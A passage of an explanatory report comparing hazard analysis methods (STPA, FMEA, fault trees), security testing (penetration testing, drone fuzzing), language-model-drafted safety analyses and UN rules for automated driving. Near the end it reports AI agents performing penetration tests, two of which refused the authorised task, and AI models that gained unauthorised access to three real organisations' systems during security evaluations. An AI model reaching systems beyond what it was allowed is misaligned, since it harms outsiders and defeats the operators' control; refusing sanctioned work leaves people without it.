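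STPA identified 22 hazards and FMEA 21. According to the paper's text, the methods shared 13 hazards, while STPA alone found 9 and FMEA alone 8. But in the paper's list of matches, two STPA hazards each match two FMEA hazards, so the 13 shared FMEA hazards correspond to only 11 STPA hazards. STPA alone therefore found 11 hazards, not 9.

The published percentages for each type of hazard also fit this corrected split. They give the following counts, in which one hazard can belong to several types:

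| Type of hazard | Only STPA (11 hazards) | Only FMEA (8 hazards) | Both (11 hazards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Component failure | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Interaction of components | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole system | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

FMEA and STPA each found six component failures that the other method missed. Sulaman and colleagues write that FMEA found more, but this is true only as a percentage of each method's unique hazards (75% against 54%). STPA found five interaction hazards in total and FMEA found three. Supporters of STPA would expect it to find more, but the difference is too small to prove much.

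The individual hazards show more clearly what each method draws attention to. Three of the hazards that only STPA found were cases of the car braking unnecessarily, which is the subject of the second STPA question. Only FMEA found a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking and an attack in which someone imitates a measuring device. STPA listed causes in more detail, especially lost or delayed messages between components. FMEA rated the risk of each failure, for which STPA has no step.

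The researchers didn't measure the effort precisely. They estimated afterwards that both analyses took about the same time.

### Effectiveness without a complete list

Sulaman and colleagues call a method effective if it finds many relevant hazards and few irrelevant ones. As with defects, nobody knows the total number of hazards, so comparisons usually use the combined list of those the methods found. For the collision avoidance system, this list has 30 hazards after duplicates are merged. STPA found 22 of them (73%) and FMEA found 19 (63%).

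The overlap gives a rough estimate of the true total, by the method described earlier for defects:

22 × 19 ÷ 11 = 38 hazards

By this estimate, there were eight hazards that neither method found, which lowers effectiveness to 58% for STPA and 50% for FMEA. The real figures are probably lower, since the estimation method tends to put the total number of hazards too low.

The counts also depend on how finely an analyst divides the hazards. The STPA list has three entries for a failure to reduce engine torque, one for each command that could reduce it. Treating them as one hazard would cut STPA's total from 22 to 20 without changing the analysis.

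Analyst skill is a bigger problem. Suppose a good analyst finds 70% of the hazards with any method and a weaker one finds 50%. If each uses a different method, two equally effective methods will seem to differ by 20 percentage points. STPA and FMEA differed by only 10 points on the collision avoidance system, with one analyst for each, so analyst skill alone could explain the difference.

The student experiment controlled better for differences in skill between groups because every group used all three methods, so a strong group would have raised the results of each. It can't show how experts would have done. Sulaman and colleagues suggest comparing two or more teams of three or four analysts, each using one method. A comprehensive list by experienced analysts could serve as a benchmark.

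Asking analysts which method they prefer wouldn't show which one works better. In *A controlled experiment on component fault trees*, 18 people from industry and academia used both ordinary fault trees and component fault trees, a newer kind. Their ratings of the two methods differed significantly, but the number of correct solutions didn't.

### The case for FMEA and fault trees

FMEA and FTA have been used for decades. Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, and many engineers know how to read and criticise one. An FMEA row identifies a part that somebody is responsible for, and a fault tree can give the probability of an accident. STPA by itself gives neither a probability nor a ranking, so a team with 320 scenarios needs another way to decide which to deal with first.

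Supporters of STPA can reply that fault-tree probabilities are often unreliable. A brake manufacturer may have failure records for thousands of brakes, but nobody has such records for a new neural network in a new city. In the braking example, changing one assumption about rain changed the answer tenfold. This is a good reason to distrust the final number, but the tree is still useful because its cut sets show that one shared cause can defeat both sensors, whatever its probability.

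### The case for STPA

The main argument for STPA is that serious accidents in software-controlled systems often come from unsafe interactions, while FMEA and FTA focus on failures. Several comparisons support this. In one, described by Sulaman and colleagues, STPA found all the causes in the existing fault tree analysis of a Japanese cargo spacecraft, and some others. In another, on a procedure for aircraft changing altitude over oceans, STPA led to 19 safety requirements missing from two official documents.

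However, the developers of STPA took part in many of these comparisons. A new analysis also has an advantage when it follows an old one, because any additional hazards count in its favour and nobody tries the older method again. Leveson and colleagues reworked an aircraft braking example from ARP 4761, an aviation safety guideline, and found hazards that the original had left out. In the mailing list discussion *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* (2014), one engineer accepted this as a standard way to compare methods but was wary of generalising from it. He agreed that the traditional methods weren't good enough.

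FMEA can also cover software. An analyst who lists "the object's class keeps changing" as a failure mode will identify the same late braking as in the STPA example. On the collision avoidance system, 13 of FMEA's 19 merged hazards involved software, compared with 16 of STPA's 22, so the claim that traditional methods can't identify software errors is too strong. The remaining argument for STPA is that its questions make software hazards harder to overlook. This is plausible, and the student results support it, but an experienced FMEA analyst may ask similar questions without being prompted.

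STPA took 23% longer than FMEA in the student experiment, although supporters also say that it takes less effort. They reason that FMEA starts from every possible failure, while STPA follows only those that lead to a hazard. The three systems were small, and FMEA's list of failures grows with the number of parts, so STPA might save time on a complete car, but neither experiment tested anything that large.

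These methods can be combined. On the collision avoidance system, adding FMEA to STPA raised the number of known hazards from 22 to 30 but roughly doubled the effort. A second analyst using STPA might have produced much of the same gain, but the study did not test this.

### Drafts by language models

Language models can write worksheets and scenarios in minutes, and researchers have started to check the results. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o the control diagram of an aircraft's wheel brakes, along with lists of losses and hazards. People familiar with STPA then judged 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios.

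| Judgment | Unsafe control actions | Loss scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and useful | 39 | 49 |
| Correct but useless | 6 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 5 | 0 |

The 98% score for loss scenarios is misleading. The hazard list included examples from other systems, such as a satellite and a nuclear power plant, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned these, including one about a satellite communication error. The judges marked all 22 as correct and useful, although they had nothing to do with wheel brakes. Counting them as wrong lowers the score to 27 out of 50, or 54%. The wheel-brake example also came from a public handbook that may have been in the model's training data.

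Earlier results were weaker, but how weak depends on how success is defined. Raeisdanaei and colleagues report that Diemert and Weber found less than half of a model's outputs correct. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) cites the same researchers for a figure of 64%, which is the share of answers that contained useful information, whether or not they were fully correct.

A high share of correct entries doesn't show how many hazards are missing. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) measured both for unsafe control actions. Repeated queries to a model quickly raised the share of actions found, but it levelled off at around 92%, while the share of correct entries kept falling. Further queries to check the entries helped remove false ones. If a system had 100 known unsafe control actions, about eight would still be missing, and asking the same model again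 would probably not find them.

Models have more trouble with ratings than with descriptions. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) tested nine models on hazard analysis and risk assessment for cars, a related method in which engineers rate how severe a hazardous event is, how often the situation occurs and whether the driver can control it. A fixed table turns these ratings into a safety level. The benchmark has 3,000 industrial cases, all about unintended drive force. Two engineers reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the annotations.

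The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.261 for the safety level on a scale where 1 is perfect and every level has equal weight. Most models identified the people at risk almost perfectly, but none scored above 0.20 out of 1 for matching the engineers' account of how the malfunction leads to danger. Another language model scored the written answers, and its judgments agreed closely with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180.

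Asking the models to write out their reasoning increased a dangerous error. They wrongly rated hazards as needing no special safety measures in 41.0% of the relevant cases with written reasoning, compared with 14.9% without it. A plausible explanation doesn't guarantee a correct rating, though newer models may do better.

Other papers have found similar weaknesses. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review, reports that models speed up writing and suggest new failure modes but rate severity, likelihood and detectability inconsistently. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) compared engineering documents written by models with experts' versions and found that the models' documents contained estimates without any basis. Such estimates would be particularly harmful in a fault tree because the final probability depends on each one.

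Errors in a tree's structure can be just as serious. Experts wrote three of the 126 fault trees in *JFTA-Bench* (2026) by hand. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the others, which experts then reviewed. If a model wrote OR instead of AND between the two sensors in the braking example, the calculated probability of not braking would rise from 0.00011 to about 0.02, which is about 180 times the correct value.

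Evidence on time saved is much weaker than evidence on accuracy. *The Competence Shadow* mentions suppliers who claim that their tools cut certification effort by 60% to 80%. Neither Raeisdanaei and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues timed engineers working with and without a model.

The time saved depends on how long the engineer spends checking the model's drafts and looking for what it missed. Suppose an engineer needs six minutes to write an unsafe control action and two minutes to check a drafted one. Writing 39 by hand takes 234 minutes, while checking 50 drafts to obtain 39 useful ones takes 100, a saving of 57%. If the engineer then spends another 100 minutes looking for missed actions, the saving falls to 15%. A manager who has seen the first draft appear in minutes may not allow time for that search, and *The Competence Shadow* warns that the resulting gaps could go unnoticed until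 an accident. According to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), the model's guidance may also lead developers without safety training to a more superficial analysis.

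## Penetration testing and fuzzing compared with other security tests

FMEA, fault trees and STPA deal mostly with accidents, while security tests deal with deliberate attacks. In the most detailed empirical comparison of security tests, almost none of the weaknesses were found by more than one of the four methods. That comparison tested a medical-records system, so the evidence on drones comes from separate studies.

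### How a penetration test runs

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had ten professionals and several AI agents test the computer science network of a large university. Their study shows the usual stages:

1. Scope. The owner lists the systems that testers may attack. In this case there were about 8,000 machines in 12 parts of the network.
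2. Rules. The university banned destructive and very disruptive actions, and its policy gave legal protection to testers who followed it.
3. Reconnaissance. Testers find out which machines and services exist.
4. Attempts. Testers try to exploit the weaknesses they suspect, and use any access they gain to look further.
5. Report. Testers document each weakness so that staff can confirm and fix it.

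A penetration test differs from a scan because testers try to exploit the weaknesses they find, which shows what an attacker could achieve. Testers can also combine weaknesses, for example by using a password left on an unimportant machine to get into an important one.

### How fuzzing differs

A penetration tester has a goal, such as gaining control of a server, and changes the plan along the way. A fuzzer only generates inputs and checks for failures, so it can run overnight after every software update. When it finds an input that makes the program fail, somebody still has to work out whether an attacker could use that failure.

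*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) compares static analysis with tools that run the program, such as fuzzers. Tools that run the program need several hours to have a good chance of finding vulnerabilities, while static analysis can scan a large program in under an hour. However, static analysis can raise false alarms, whereas every failure in a running program points to a real weakness.

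### Coverage when the opponent adapts

A team can state what share of its machines, or of the known types of attack, a test included, but an attacker isn't limited to those and can try something else when one approach fails. The experts in the VALU3S project similarly listed previously unknown vulnerabilities among the things penetration testing can miss.

High effectiveness also gives less protection against an attacker than against random failures. Suppose a system has ten exploitable weaknesses, and a test finds each one with a probability of 90%, independently of the others:

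probability of finding all ten = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

In the other 65% of cases at least one weakness remains, and an attacker may need only one. Fixing nine of the ten weaknesses would cut the failure rate by 90% if they were equally likely causes of random failures, but it might not delay a determined attacker.

The university test shows that one tester may find only a small share of the vulnerabilities. The ten professionals found 49 different vulnerabilities in total. Most of the professionals found the same two, but usually only one or two people found each of the others. The average professional had about seven valid findings, or 14% of the total, and the two most productive had 13 each, or 27%. A single tester's report therefore gives little information about which vulnerabilities remain, even if every finding in it is correct.

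### Four methods on one medical-records system

Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, applied four methods to OpenMRS, an open-source medical-records system with nearly four million lines of code:

- Systematic manual penetration testing: people carried out 131 written test cases based on a security standard.
- Exploratory manual penetration testing: 62 students each spent three hours looking for vulnerabilities in whatever way they thought best.
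- Dynamic scanning: two tools sent malformed inputs to the running application, much as a fuzzer does.
- Static analysis: two tools searched the source code for suspicious patterns.

The hourly rates in the table come from student teams, and the other figures come from the full study. The types are the ten categories of the OWASP Top Ten, a widely used list of web application security risks.

| | Systematic manual | Exploratory manual | Dynamic scanning | Static analysis |
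|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found | 37 | 185 | 23 | 823 |
| Of these, more severe | 32 | 165 | 17 | 142 |
| Found by this method alone | 11 | 157 | 13 | 822 |
| Types found, out of ten | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Vulnerabilities per hour | 0.69 | 2.22 | 0.55 | 1.17 |

The four methods together found 1,033 vulnerabilities, of which 1,003 (97%) were found by only one method. Static analysis had only one vulnerability in common with the other three. Omitting any one method would have missed some vulnerabilities, but omitting dynamic scanning would have missed only 13.

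The small overlap also shows a limit of the formula for estimating the total number of defects. Static analysis and exploratory testing had one vulnerability in common, so the formula gives

185 × 823 ÷ 1 ≈ 152,000 vulnerabilities

This number is meaningless because the two methods look for different kinds of defect, which makes the estimate far too high.

The methods differed in the types they found. Only systematic testing found a case of server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests for them. Only the two manual methods found weaknesses in security logging, 12 in all. Exploratory testing found 119 of the 150 more severe injection flaws, which let an attacker pass off commands as ordinary data. Over half of the static analysis findings fit none of the ten types.

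### How counting changes the ranking

Exploratory testing found the largest number of severe vulnerabilities only because Elder and colleagues regraded 233 findings from static analysis. The static analysis tools had rated these findings as highly severe because the functions involved lacked protection against forged requests. Elder and colleagues judged that each one posed little risk and moved them all to the less severe group, which seems reasonable. Otherwise static analysis would have had 375 severe vulnerabilities, more than twice as many as exploratory testing. Dynamic scanning reported the missing protection as one vulnerability of low severity.

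The hourly rates depend just as much on how vulnerabilities are counted. The rate of 2.22 for exploratory testing includes repeat finds of the same vulnerability by different students. The 62 students submitted 484 reports in about 186 hours, and 185 vulnerabilities remained after the researchers removed duplicates and errors. As a group, the students therefore found about one distinct vulnerability an hour. This is below the rate for static analysis, although that rate might also fall if many teams examined the same code.

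Experience also matters. The researchers estimated that they found 18 to 32 vulnerabilities an hour with static analysis, at least 15 times as many as the students. They did no exploratory testing of their own, so the study can't show which method is faster for experienced people.

Elder and colleagues extended earlier work by Austin, Williams and others on three smaller health-record systems. *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques* (2013) also found little overlap between the methods' findings, and no method that discovered every type of vulnerability. But its hourly rates showed the opposite pattern. On OpenEMR, one of the three systems, dynamic scanning found 71 vulnerabilities an hour and exploratory testing found 0.4.

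Elder and colleagues suspect that the earlier study counted every correct alert as a separate vulnerability. On OpenMRS, dynamic scanning produced 787 correct alerts for only 23 vulnerabilities, or about 34 alerts for each. At that ratio, the earlier study's 71 vulnerabilities an hour would fall to about two, so the counting rule could explain most of the method's apparent advantage.

The choice of test cases also affected the results. In the earlier work, 42% of the systematic test cases concerned logging, as did 99 of the 136 vulnerabilities they revealed. Elder and colleagues devoted 4% of their test cases to logging and found three logging vulnerabilities through systematic testing. Systematic testing mainly finds the types of weakness that its test cases target.

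Tools of the same kind can differ greatly. False alarms made up 91% of the alerts from one of the two dynamic scanners and 5% from the other, compared with 2% from the static analysis tools together. A team that chose its method based on one scanner's results could easily reject the wrong method.

### What applies to autonomous systems

OpenMRS stores and displays records, and people decide what to do with them, so it is not an autonomous system. The methods probably overlap little on autonomous systems too, because static analysis examines the code while the other methods examine the running program. The warnings about duplicates and counting rules apply to any comparison of this kind.

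The hourly rates and the ranking of the methods don't apply to drones. Injection flaws in web pages matter for the website through which a company manages its drones, but much less for the software that keeps a drone level. OpenMRS is also written largely in Java and JavaScript. Java prevents many memory errors that are possible in C, which is used in some drone software, so a fuzzer may find more flaws in a drone than a dynamic scanner found in OpenMRS. None of the four methods tested physical behaviour.

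Ease of use also affects which methods a team adopts. Elder and colleagues analysed comments from 12 student teams. Eight described effort as a drawback of manual testing, and none described effort as an advantage. Yet the hours they recorded showed that manual testing was at least as efficient as dynamic scanning. *Applying Software Security Assessments in Realistic Contexts* (Elder, 2024) reports that using more methods can improve the results, but that practitioners often consider fewer to be enough.

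### Fuzzing drone software

The simplest way to fuzz a drone is to send random data to the code that reads its incoming messages. The drone company Auterion did this with software used in PX4, an open-source autopilot. According to Auterion's *Improving the security of PX4 by fuzz testing the MAVLink C parser*, the test found one new security bug and one already known to developers. Incoming messages are an obvious route for an attacker, so even one bug in the code that reads them may be important.

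However, random data rarely forms a valid command, and many drone bugs, such as the ArduPilot parachute bug described earlier, appear only after valid commands. A fuzzer that detects only software crashes would also miss a drone that flies into the ground while its program keeps running normally.

Kim, Ozmen and colleagues (2021), in *PGFUZZ*, addressed both problems by giving the fuzzer safety rules. One rule was that the vehicle must switch to a fail-safe mode when its engine is hotter than 100°C. The method has four steps:

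1. Write each rule as a logical formula, including any time limits.
2. Analyse the program to find the commands, settings and environmental conditions that can affect the rule.
3. Run a simulated vehicle, measure how close it comes to breaking the rule, and favour changes to the inputs that bring it closer.
4. When it breaks the rule, remove the inputs that made no difference, so that developers can find the cause.

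The rules serve as the test oracle, and the measured distance guides the search. Suppose one set of inputs heats the engine to 70°C and another heats it to 95°C. Neither breaks the rule, but the fuzzer continues from the hotter run because 95°C is closer to the temperature at which the fail-safe mode should start. Random testing would not use this difference to choose its next inputs.

Kim and colleagues tested three control programs, ArduPilot, PX4 and Paparazzi, against 56 rules and found 156 previously unknown bugs in 48 hours. The developers confirmed 106 of them (68%) and had fixed nine by the time the paper appeared. In one case, a vehicle drifted unpredictably because it didn't switch to its GPS fail-safe mode when conditions changed.

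The 106 confirmed bugs amount to 2.2 per hour of fuzzing, which is by coincidence almost the same as the students' rate for exploratory testing of OpenMRS. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because fuzzing is measured in machine time and exploratory testing in staff time, and because a bug that breaks a safety rule isn't always one that an attacker can exploit. The 48 hours of fuzzing also exclude the time spent writing the rules and checking 156 reports.

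The 50 unconfirmed bugs may still be real, because developers may not have examined them or may have regarded the behaviour as intended. The results don't show what share of the programs' bugs the fuzzer found. This kind of fuzzer can't find violations of a rule that nobody wrote, and it needs a simulator that reproduces the relevant behaviour.

### Attacks on sensors

An attacker doesn't always need a bug in the code. *IMUFUZZER* (2025) concerns attacks that add noise to a drone's sensor measurements, which can make the drone crash. The control software may process false measurements exactly as designed and still issue a dangerous command. A code review, or a fuzzer that tests only the message-reading software, can easily miss this vulnerability.

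Such attacks are hard to find because their effect depends on what the drone is doing. Noise that barely disturbs a drone high in the air might tip it over during landing. If testers try 20 kinds of noise at 10 strengths in 100 combinations of speed, height and manoeuvre, they need 20,000 runs. At one minute a run, this takes about two weeks, even without varying when the noise starts.

*IMUFUZZER* generates realistic noise and uses feedback from earlier tests to choose later ones. This resembles guided fault injection, but the worst case is also realistic here because an attacker can wait until the drone is landing. Random sensor faults can happen at any moment and usually do no harm, so estimates of how often they cause accidents can't show how safe a drone is from attack.

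### AI penetration testers

Penetration testing has been expensive because it depends on skilled people. Lin and colleagues built ARTEMIS to find out whether AI agents could do the work more cheaply. In this program, one language model supervises others that pursue several leads at once. They tested one version that used only GPT-5 and another that used a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

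The table covers ten hours of work. The cost per valid finding is calculated from the published figures, using an hourly rate of $60 for professionals. The last column adds the time needed to check each report, assuming a professional takes one hour per report.

| Tester | Reports | Valid | Cost per hour | Cost per valid finding | With checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 (82%) | $59 | $66 | $139 |
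| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 (55%) | $18 | $30 | $140 |
| Average professional | 7.1 | 6.9 (97%) | $60 | $87 | $149 |
| Top-ranked professional | 13 | 13 (100%) | $60 | $46 | $106 |

The mixed version came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, but it cost nearly as much per hour as they did. The $18 version came seventh, and almost half of its reports were wrong. The high rank and the low price belong to different versions, so citing them together is misleading.

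The GPT-5 version is by far the cheapest tester if checking a report takes only a few minutes, but if it takes an hour, most of the agents' price advantage disappears and the top-ranked professional is cheapest. Human prices are also uncertain. The $60 comes from an average salary, but the participants received $2,000 each, or about $290 per valid finding.

The agents and the professionals missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a system with a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS could hardly use. ARTEMIS also mistook some failed logins for successful ones. But it found a flaw in an old server that no professional found, because their browsers would not load its page. When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed, it found each of them at least once. It seems to have had more trouble recognising where to look than carrying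 out the test.

The researchers who built ARTEMIS also designed the scoring formula behind the ranking, but the mixed version would still have come second by severity alone and third by number of valid findings. The test's short length is a bigger limitation, because penetration tests usually last one or two weeks. Ten people are also too few for firm statistical conclusions. The university's staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked.

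The other agents did much worse. Two refused the task, one found nothing, and OpenAI's Codex stopped in under 20 minutes. Three of these four ran on GPT-5, as did the cheaper version of ARTEMIS, so the software around a model can matter as much as the model. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

### The risk to outsiders

Coverage, cost and effectiveness don't measure harm to people who have no part in the test. Even a simple network scan can overload a service that others depend on. Lin and colleagues therefore had someone watch the agents at all times, ready to stop them, while the university's IT staff monitored the network. The hourly cost of ARTEMIS doesn't include the observer's or the IT staff's time. If the observer earned $30 an hour, that alone would raise the cost of the $18 version to $48 an hour.

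According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's AI models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security evaluations. A misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the internet, although the models were told they had no internet access.

A team can include this risk as an expected cost:

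expected harm per test = probability of an incident × damage to outsiders

Suppose using an agent instead of a professional saves $420 on a ten-hour test, and an incident would cause $1 million of damage. If one test in 10,000 leads to an incident, the expected harm is $100 and the agent is cheaper overall. If one in 1,000 does, the expected harm is $1,000, more than twice the saving. The probability is hard to estimate, and the team may ignore the risk because somebody else suffers the damage.

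The damage can also be physical when the target is an autonomous system. A tester who interferes with a drone in flight could make it fall on someone. Testing a simulated drone, or a real one in a closed hall, removes most of this danger. But a simulated drone may respond differently to false sensor signals than a real one, and a drone in a hall may lack its usual connections to satellites and company servers, which an attacker could target.

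## How regulators and standards combine the methods

The United Nations approach to automated driving combines simulation, physical tests, an audit, and monitoring after sale. The manufacturer has to argue that the combined results show the car is safe. Older safety standards instead grade individual methods according to the risk involved. Neither approach specifies how much evidence from one method can replace evidence from another, so engineers have to decide this for each project.

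### The United Nations assessment method

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum where the main car-making countries agree on technical rules for vehicles. UNECE's *New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving (NATM) Guidelines* (2023) cover how to validate automated driving systems. The NATM consists of a scenario catalogue and five ways of validating a system, according to ASAM's *Homologation and the Transforming Role of Technical Services*. Each of the five is used to answer a different question.

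| Part | Question | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Does the system respond safely to many variations of a scenario? | Runs are cheap, safe and easy to repeat | The models may be wrong |
| Track tests | Does the real car do the same in selected scenarios? | A real car in conditions that testers control | Slow to set up, with few variations |
| Real-world tests | Does the car cope with ordinary traffic? | Includes events nobody thought to stage | Dangerous events are rare and hard to repeat |
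| Audit | Does the manufacturer manage risks properly from design to software updates? | Covers decisions that no test run shows | Good procedures can still produce an unsafe car |
| Monitoring in service | Is the car as safe in use as the manufacturer claimed? | Large mileages under real conditions | The public is already exposed to the risk |

The catalogue of driving situations connects simulation, track tests, road tests and monitoring after sale. An entry might describe a car cutting in at 60 to 120 km/h, with a gap of 5 to 50 metres. A manufacturer can simulate thousands of combinations of speed and gap, stage a few on a track, and look for cut-ins during road tests and after sale. If customers' cars meet a situation that isn't in the catalogue, the manufacturer can add it and simulate it.

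*Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (DGITM, 2023), a French transport ministry paper, quotes a UN definition of the catalogue's coverage as the share of all cases that were considered. In practice, "all cases" again means the cases on a list someone has drawn up.

Negotiation partly determines what goes on the list. In May 2026, UN experts discussed a proposal to count animals as road users, according to the meeting reports in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The draft rules already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether a car should have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the decision.

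The catalogue can also give several methods the same blind spot. Suppose simulation and track tests each miss 20% of a car's dangerous behaviours. If they missed them independently, only 4% would escape both. But suppose half of each method's misses, or 10% of the dangerous behaviours, occur in situations missing from the catalogue. Then both methods miss that 10%, and the total that escapes is

0.10 + 0.90 × (0.10 ÷ 0.90)² ≈ 0.11

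or 11%. More simulated or staged runs of the same scenarios can't reduce the 10%. Road tests and monitoring can, because they don't depend on the list.

### The 2026 regulation

The UN forum adopted global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026 (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). The rules exist in two versions because the countries belong to two different agreements.

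The version under the 1958 agreement is UN Regulation No. 185. It is binding on countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. It is due to take effect around the end of January 2027, because a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had estimated that it would take roughly a month. The regulation will be stopped only if more than a fifth of the parties object. An AFP report, The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, puts the number of parties at 62, so this would take 13 objections. That is unlikely, since more than half of the parties took part in the vote and all of those agreed.

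Thirteen countries, including the United States, China and Canada, voted for the version under the 1998 agreement, which doesn't provide for mutual recognition. According to the US road safety agency's notice *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (NHTSA, 2026), each signatory is expected to start incorporating some or all of the rules into national law, or explain in writing why it can't. The vote alone therefore doesn't change what a manufacturer must do in the United States.

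UNECE reports that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, with evidence for each claim. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car avoids pedestrians at night on city streets. The evidence could be 10,000 simulated encounters and 100 on a track, and the manufacturer would have to argue that the simulated pedestrians are realistic enough and that the chosen streets represent the rest.

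Fixed tests are easier to compare and leave less to an assessor's judgment. However, a manufacturer can tune a car to pass tests it knows in advance, and no short list of tests can represent city traffic. A safety case can cover much more, but two authorities may judge the same argument differently. Mutual recognition makes this more serious, because an approval from a lenient authority is also valid in the other countries. UN experts are writing guidance to make assessments more consistent, and UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) scheduled a revised draft for September 2026.

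The required level of safety is also hard to measure. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), written by lawyers shortly before the vote, says the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Nobody publishes a separate crash rate for such drivers.

### What a simulation has to show

Manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News. The European Union has had similar rules since the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets out five properties to assess:

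- Capability: what the simulation can represent, and the risks of relying on it.
- Accuracy: how closely its results match measured data.
- Correctness: whether its data and algorithms are sound.
- Usability: what training and experience its users need.
- Fitness for purpose: whether it suits the conditions and the system under test.

A simulator can have some of these properties without the others. For example, one that predicts braking distance on dry roads to within 20 centimetres is accurate, but it isn't fit for testing a car on ice.

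The UN guidelines also recommend comparing virtual with physical tests and justifying any conclusion that goes beyond the scenarios compared, as Lambertenghi and colleagues note in their 2026 review. They add that such a comparison supports only a limited claim. For example, similar braking in the simulated and real cars doesn't show that the real camera will detect a pedestrian. A late proposal for the UN rules, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of every simulation toolchain. This would help assessors spot results from outside the tested range.

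*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) compares five credibility frameworks, including the EU's, which it calls general and qualitative. Its more basic criticism is that all five assess a single model, while a driving simulator joins many models together. Suppose the camera model detects obstacles 0.1 seconds too early, the brake model responds 0.1 seconds too early, and the tolerance for each is 0.15 seconds. Both models pass, but together they make the simulated car brake 0.2 seconds too early, which at 54 km/h shortens its stopping distance by 3 metres. Assessors therefore need to compare the whole simulation with a real car, as well as check its parts.

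The same questions arise for other vehicle rules. UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) reports that participants in a May 2026 workshop still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility for virtual testing.

### Grades in functional safety standards

Standards committees began grading individual methods long before the UN method. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in many industries, and ISO 26262 adapts it to the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. Both deal with functional safety, or protection against hazards caused by malfunctions.

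The grades depend on an integrity level. In ISO 26262, this is the safety level that engineers derive from their ratings of a hazard, as in the SAFARI benchmark. It is called the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) and runs from A, the lowest, to D. Part 6 of the standard then grades methods for each level. These are four of its entries for software integration testing, where "+" means recommended and "++" highly recommended:

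| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests based on requirements | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Interface tests | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Fault injection | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Comparison of model and code | + | + | ++ | ++ |

Fault injection moves up a grade at level C, or only at D for tests of single software units. Even two pluses don't make it compulsory. The team may choose another combination of methods, including methods not in the table, but it should prefer those with higher grades and must justify its choice.

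The table also doesn't specify how many faults to inject. One team might inject ten and another 36,000, and an assessor would have to judge from each team's reasons whether that was enough. The grade doesn't reflect cost either. Ebert and Weyrich gave fault injection a minus for efficiency. That is consistent with its two pluses at level D, because an expensive method can be worth using when a failure could kill someone.

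IEC 61508 grades methods as "highly recommended", "recommended", "no recommendation" or "not recommended" at each safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. Interface testing, for example, is recommended at SIL 1 and 2 and highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4. "Not recommended" means that the standard advises against the method, as it does for using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

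Committees agreed on these grades, and the tables cite no measurements of how many defects each method finds. Critics object that the levels look more precise than the evidence behind them. At SIL 3, a safety function in continuous use must fail dangerously less than once in 10 million hours, and at SIL 4 less than once in 100 million. Nobody has shown that using the extra methods recommended for SIL 4 makes software ten times more reliable. Critics also worry that teams will treat the tables as checklists.

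Defenders of the tables can answer that measuring failure rates isn't a practical alternative. By the same calculation as for road miles, demonstrating the SIL 4 rate with 95% confidence would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or 34,000 years on one machine. The tables also collect the experience of many companies, set a common minimum and give an auditor something to check. These are good reasons to have the tables, but they don't show that the individual grades are right. Researchers could test some of the grades by planting faults in the same software and comparing teams that use the methods for different levels. The NASA rover experiment did something similar for single methods. Its functional tests missed at least half of the planted defects, although this kind of testing gets the top grade at every level of the ISO table.

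These standards also leave out some of the risks of autonomous systems. A car that brakes too late because its software keeps reclassifying an object may have no malfunction. A separate standard, ISO 21448, deals with such hazards.

### Making the methods check each other

Neither the UN method nor the tables explain in detail what to do when two methods give conflicting results. Researchers in Bristol developed corroborative verification and validation for this purpose, which uses formal proof, simulation and physical experiments to check the same property. *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues, 2022) describes how it could work for automated cars.

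Of the three methods, proof covers the most cases but is the least realistic, physical testing is the reverse, and simulation falls in between. A proof usually deals with only one property at a time, while a single simulation run can check many.

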